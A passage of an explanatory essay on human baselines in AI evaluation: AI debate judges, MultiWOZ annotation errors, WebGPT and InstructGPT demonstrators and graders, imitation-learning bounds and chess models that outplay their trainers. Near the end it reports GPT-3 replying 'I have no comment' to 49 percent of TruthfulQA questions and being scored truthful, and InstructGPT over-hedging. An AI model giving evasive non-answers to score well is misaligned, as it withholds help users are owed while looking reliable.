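The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below chance. Its final score of 53 out of 92 is not distinguishable from guessing, nor is it clearly better than the consultancy group's. The experiment is good evidence that debate can help people recover from a bad start, but weaker evidence that it helps them reach the truth.

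Model judges had mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a true general belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false general belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |

The last two rows report an attempt to imitate people who begin with an opinion. The prompt gave the model a belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, and then asked about a specific point, such as American policy towards them in the 1970s. Since the false general belief implies the false specific answer, the 13.1 percent mostly measures how closely the model followed the prompt. The prompt also told the model to stay true to the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the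 debate gave it strong reasons, so a judge that doesn't change its mind may just be following the first of these instructions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about model judges. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. After debates between two copies of GPT-4o, their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. GPT-4o scored 69.8 percent as a judge. When given a persona copied from one of the human participants, including age, education, politics and views on COVID-19, it scored 78.5 percent.

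The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because they emphasise different quantities. Rahman and colleagues compared judges' accuracy after the debate. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 also beat people on that measure in the 2026 study, with 90 and 79 percent against 58. The doubts raised in that study are about how much the debate added to what the models already knew. A model that is already 85 percent accurate before the debate can improve only a little, but a clever false argument can make it much less accurate.

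A view on masks or vaccines only loosely suggests an answer to a narrow factual question about COVID-19, so GPT-4o could play its assigned persona and still use its own knowledge. In the 2026 study, by contrast, the assigned belief pointed directly to one of the two answers.

Other design differences may also have mattered. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources and let participants question them over three rounds, and each participant judged almost nine debates on average. In the 2026 study, the debaters had no privileged sources, and each person read a single finished debate. The 2026 study suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This fits the experiments with hidden stories and would explain why people gained more from debate than well-informed models did. But the study did not vary the knowledge gap directly, so this explanation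 is tentative.

High accuracy doesn't make a model a good substitute for a particular person. Rahman and colleagues gave each persona the same claims and debates as the person it imitated, and their verdicts agreed 66.1 percent of the time. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5 and 70.1 percent and unrelated errors would agree about 61 percent of the time. The personas made the model more accurate, but GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, at 67.9 percent.

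Copies of one model also make a poor panel of judges. In the 2026 study, combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 percent, the best human result. Expanding a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 judges from three to seven produced no significant gain, as one would expect if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. When three copies discussed a case, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 18 percent of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas reversed this pattern.

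## People who play the assistant so that a model can learn

The debaters at New York University played an AI system so that researchers could study its effect on a judge, but people have also played computer systems to help build them. Around 1980, John F. Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, was designing a calendar program that would understand typed English. At first he sat out of sight and wrote every reply himself. He then wrote code to handle the requests he had seen, gradually replacing his own part until the program could run alone. After 16 trials it recognised 86 to 97 percent of what people typed, depending on the measure. Kelley called the method Wizard of Oz, after the man behind the curtain in the children's novel.

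Kelley studied the conversations and wrote the rules himself. Once statistical models could learn from text directly, researchers began to hire people to produce such conversations in bulk as training data.

### Ten thousand conversations with a clerk

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) was the largest early collection, with 10,438 typed conversations about visiting Cambridge, written by 1,249 online workers. One worker played a tourist who had instructions such as booking a four-star hotel in the centre for three people and five nights. Another played a clerk at an information centre, the part meant for the machine. The clerk entered the tourist's wishes in a web form, which searched a database, and then wrote a reply based on the results. Several workers could contribute to one conversation, so each had to read the exchange so far before continuing it.

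A model could learn from both the clerks' replies and their entries in the form, which recorded what the tourist wanted at each point. *Where is the context?* (2020) points out that the clerks chose their own responses, whereas in another dataset a schema fixed the content and workers only rephrased it. So a model trained on the clerks' conversations learns people's decisions as well as their wording.

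The entries in the form also became the answer key for tests of whether a model can work out a user's wishes from the conversation. In *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had new workers check the entries, and the corrections changed over 32 percent of the recorded states, across 40 percent of turns. One clerk had entered "Thursday" as a train's departure time. Another had recorded a request for Turkish food one turn late. The most common correction, made 6,279 times, changed a blank to "don't care". The clerks had presumably left these fields blank because a search returns the same hotels either way, but an accurate annotation would have recorded that the user had no preference.

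Only about 2 percent of the entries changed, but each state has 37 fields. If the changes had been spread evenly, about half of all states would have contained at least one (1 − 0.9816³⁷ ≈ 0.50). This matters because the usual score counts a state as correct only if every field is correct.

After these corrections, the scores of five models fell by 2 to 4 points. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) then fixed errors in a further 17.3 percent of utterances. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) attributed the inconsistencies to workers interpreting the task differently, which can happen even when they try to apply the same rules. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) corrected the validation and test sets again but kept the training data from version 2.1. All eight models tested scored much higher than before. Since the training data was the same, the models had evidently been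 losing points for the clerks' mistakes, much as careful readers did on SuperGLUE.

Some of the tourists never got everything on their list, but Budzianowski and colleagues kept only fully successful conversations for validation and testing. This fixes the human success rate at 100 percent, as on ARC-AGI-2. The better of two early models offered a suitable place and supplied every requested detail 61 percent of the time, even though it received the clerk's record of the tourist's wishes.

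### Demonstrators with the same browser

By 2021, language models could write fluently but could not operate unfamiliar software. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) wanted OpenAI's GPT-3 to research questions on the web, so they built a text-only browser with a few commands for searching, scrolling, following links and quoting. They then paid people to answer questions with it. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The people had the same information and could take the same actions as the model, with small exceptions.

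A demonstration took about 15 minutes, so the 6,209 collected represent roughly 1,550 hours of work. Five of the project's 56 contractors provided about half of its data, so the human standard was largely set by a few people.

GPT-3 first learned to imitate the demonstrations. The contractors then compared pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which they would prefer. In the final system, GPT-3 wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model ranked highest.

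On new questions, graders preferred the system's answer to a demonstrator's 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69 percent of the time. The demonstrators supplied both the training data and the human baseline. Nakano and colleagues concluded that the system used the browser at a human level. That is reasonable for the complete system, but it chose the best of 64 answers, while each demonstrator submitted one.

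Without that choice, the model would probably have lost. Graders preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-only model 68 percent of the time. If all these preferences fit on one scale, as the reward model assumes, the imitation-only model would have beaten the demonstrators about 37 percent of the time. (The odds are 0.56/0.44 divided by 0.68/0.32, or about 0.6 to 1.)

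OpenAI applied a similar method to general requests, from writing stories to summarising articles. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote ideal answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to other prompts. Here too, imitation was only the first step. Graders preferred the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to a version trained only on the written answers 73 percent of the time.

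### How copied behaviour goes wrong

One reason imitation falls short is that a learner's mistakes take it into situations the demonstrator never faced. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. The learner's expected total cost can then exceed the demonstrator's by at most

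*T*²ε

The bound holds because the learner has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at each of the *T* steps. After that, it may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most *T*. The bound can't be improved in general, because on some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of *T*.

WebGPT could take up to 100 actions per question. Suppose a learner with that many steps copies the demonstrator correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and each wrong step costs 1. The expected number of wrong steps depends on whether the learner can find its way back:

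| Steps | Recovers after each mistake | Never recovers | Bound, *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of wrong steps if the learner can recover from a mistake, and nearly quadruples it if the learner never recovers.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not teach a model to recover from mistakes, because skilled demonstrators rarely need to recover. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a video game from a human player's demonstrations, on a track that floats in space. The program kept falling off, and extra laps by the human made no difference, because they were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got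 stuck right against obstacles, because it had no examples of jumping from there.

Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects corrections on the learner's own path:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the result.
2. The learner performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The demonstrator says what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached.
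4. The learner trains on all the data so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on the learner's own path, and *u* is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. If *u* is 5 and ε is again 0.1 percent, the *uT*ε term is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200, compared with 10 and 40 for plain imitation.

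The improvement depends on *u* being small. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, as when a robot drops a glass, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. In the kart game, a fall only puts the kart back in the middle of the track. The program almost never fell after five rounds of corrections, and never after 15.

The contractors' comparisons in WebGPT and InstructGPT resemble DAgger in that people responded to the model's own output. They judged which answer was better instead of saying what they would have written, so the bound doesn't apply directly. But feedback on the model's own output is one plausible reason the comparisons added so much to the demonstrations.

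### Passing the demonstrators

The bound limits how much worse than the demonstrator a learner can be. It does not prevent the learner from being better.

Suppose three people answer yes/no questions. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a model that learned from all three and gave each answer as often as they did would also be right 70 percent of the time. If it always gave the majority's answer, it would be right 78.4 percent of the time, more often than any of the three. With eleven such people, the majority's answer would be right 92 percent of the time.

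Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for this effect in chess. They trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths:

| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's rating when it nearly always picks the likeliest move |
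|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its players |

Temperature controls how often a model picks its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move about as often as the players would in that position, blunders included. Near zero, it almost always plays the most common choice, which works like a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where all the experts face the same situations equally often, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best expert. In their chess experiments, the models outplayed the players they imitated only at low temperatures.

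The gains were concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually make decent moves but blunder, each in their own way, at decisive moments.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training data was less varied, and their measurements of common positions are consistent with this. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the measure of variety leaves out most positions from the middle of the game because almost all of them are unique. Zhang and colleagues also stress that voting removes errors and offers no evidence that a model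 can find solutions beyond a human expert.

As with GLUE's annotators, a vote doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Suppose all three people in the earlier example get the same 20 percent of the questions wrong because of a shared misconception, and each is right 87.5 percent of the time on the rest, with independent errors. Each is still right 70 percent of the time overall. The majority is now right 76.6 percent of the time, and adding more people with the same misconception can't raise that above 80 percent.

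The clerks in MultiWOZ made both individual and shared errors. A vote among several clerks would have corrected the one who typed "cent" for "centre", but if most of them left a field blank when the tourist had no preference, the vote would have kept it blank. Instructions can also cause shared errors, because everyone who follows them makes the same mistake.

### One guideline for demonstrators and graders

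InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the hedging arose partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows, an instruction that could lead a grader to give the pumpkin answer a good mark.

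The researchers are open about the general problem. They wrote the instructions that contractors followed when writing demonstrations and choosing between answers, and they settled unclear cases in a shared chat room. The same team of contractors also did the main evaluation. A high score in such a test shows that the model conforms to the instructions, but not whether the instructions describe a good assistant.

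Nakano and colleagues call their comparison with the demonstrators fair because the instructions for demonstrating and for grading emphasised very similar criteria. It is fair in the sense that the demonstrators knew what the graders would look for. But it also means that a model can win by following the instructions more consistently. Suppose the guideline asks for a source for every claim. The model always gives one, the demonstrators forget in 12 answers out of 100, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Graders then prefer the model in those 12 cases and split the other 88 evenly:

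12 + 44 = 56

That matches WebGPT's score of 56 percent, without any difference in knowledge or accuracy. There is no evidence that this happened, but the score alone can't rule it out.

Neither result is strictly circular, since the models could have lost. The comparison between InstructGPT and the original GPT-3 is closer to circular, because only InstructGPT had been trained to give the kind of answer the graders wanted. Graders preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. That figure fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour, so a good part of the original lead came from InstructGPT's training in what sort of answer to give.

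### What agreement between graders shows

Both projects measured how often people made the same choice:

| Project | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Contractors with one another | 73% |
| WebGPT | Contractors with researchers | 74% |
| InstructGPT | Contractors who wrote the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | New contractors | 77.3% |

If graders share a preference for every pair of answers and depart from it independently, agreement of 73 percent means that each grader follows that preference about 84 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for two annotators answering yes/no questions. A system whose answers were always better would then win only about 84 percent of comparisons. The same noise shrinks small leads, so WebGPT's 56 percent would correspond to better answers on about 59 percent of questions.

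High agreement among annotators doesn't show that they are right, because researchers can create it. Budzianowski and colleagues gave annotators trial tasks, corrected their work and kept those who did well. Afterwards, agreement on what each utterance was doing rose from 0.70 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good practice if the researchers' labelling scheme is sound, but it would raise agreement equally well under a bad scheme.

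Ouyang and colleagues also chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking and when flagging sensitive text, with a rough cutoff of 75 percent. The new contractors, who took no such test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the selected ones did. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement in this case, though shared instructions might.

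### Independent graders and outcome checks

The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. In another check, reward models trained on the choices of four groups of contractors predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had learned from. These results are good reasons to think the model had not just learned the tastes of particular people, but new contractors can test the guideline only if they grade without using it.

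Contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which were what the researchers ultimately cared about. A model that had learned only to please the user could have lost points in the final evaluation, so it was a somewhat harder test than grading by the training guideline.

To compare WebGPT with Reddit, Nakano and colleagues hired graders who had never seen the detailed instructions, told them briefly to consider accuracy, coherence and usefulness, and removed the citations from the model's answers. These graders preferred the model's answers 69 percent of the time, which is better evidence that ordinary readers would like them. However, the test also replaced the demonstrators' answers with Reddit's. Many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort answers, whereas a demonstrator spent about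 15 minutes on each question. Nobody reported how the independent graders would have judged the model against the demonstrators, the comparison that would separate skill from conformity.

The alternative is to check outcomes that don't depend on the guideline, such as falls from a track or wins at chess. The chess result is therefore stronger evidence than WebGPT's 56 percent that a learner can outperform its demonstrators.

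For answers in prose, the nearest equivalent is a test with its own answer key. WebGPT's contractors judged whether reliable references or common knowledge supported a claim, without having to investigate whether it was true. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw false answers based on popular misconceptions, 75 percent of WebGPT's answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. In one answer, WebGPT relied on a poor source to state that the power of thought can make a wish come true. These failures show that WebGPT's result against the demonstrators was narrow, but they don't overturn it, because the questions were unlike those it had trained on.

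InstructGPT's scores on some older benchmarks, including SQuAD, fell during the training that made graders like it more. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD and translation. Those benchmarks are also a limited measure, since classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of customers' use of the models.

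An outcome check can also reward the wrong behaviour if it measures only one thing. With a prompt to reply "I have no comment" unless it was sure, GPT-3 gave that reply to 49 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, and each of those replies counted as truthful.
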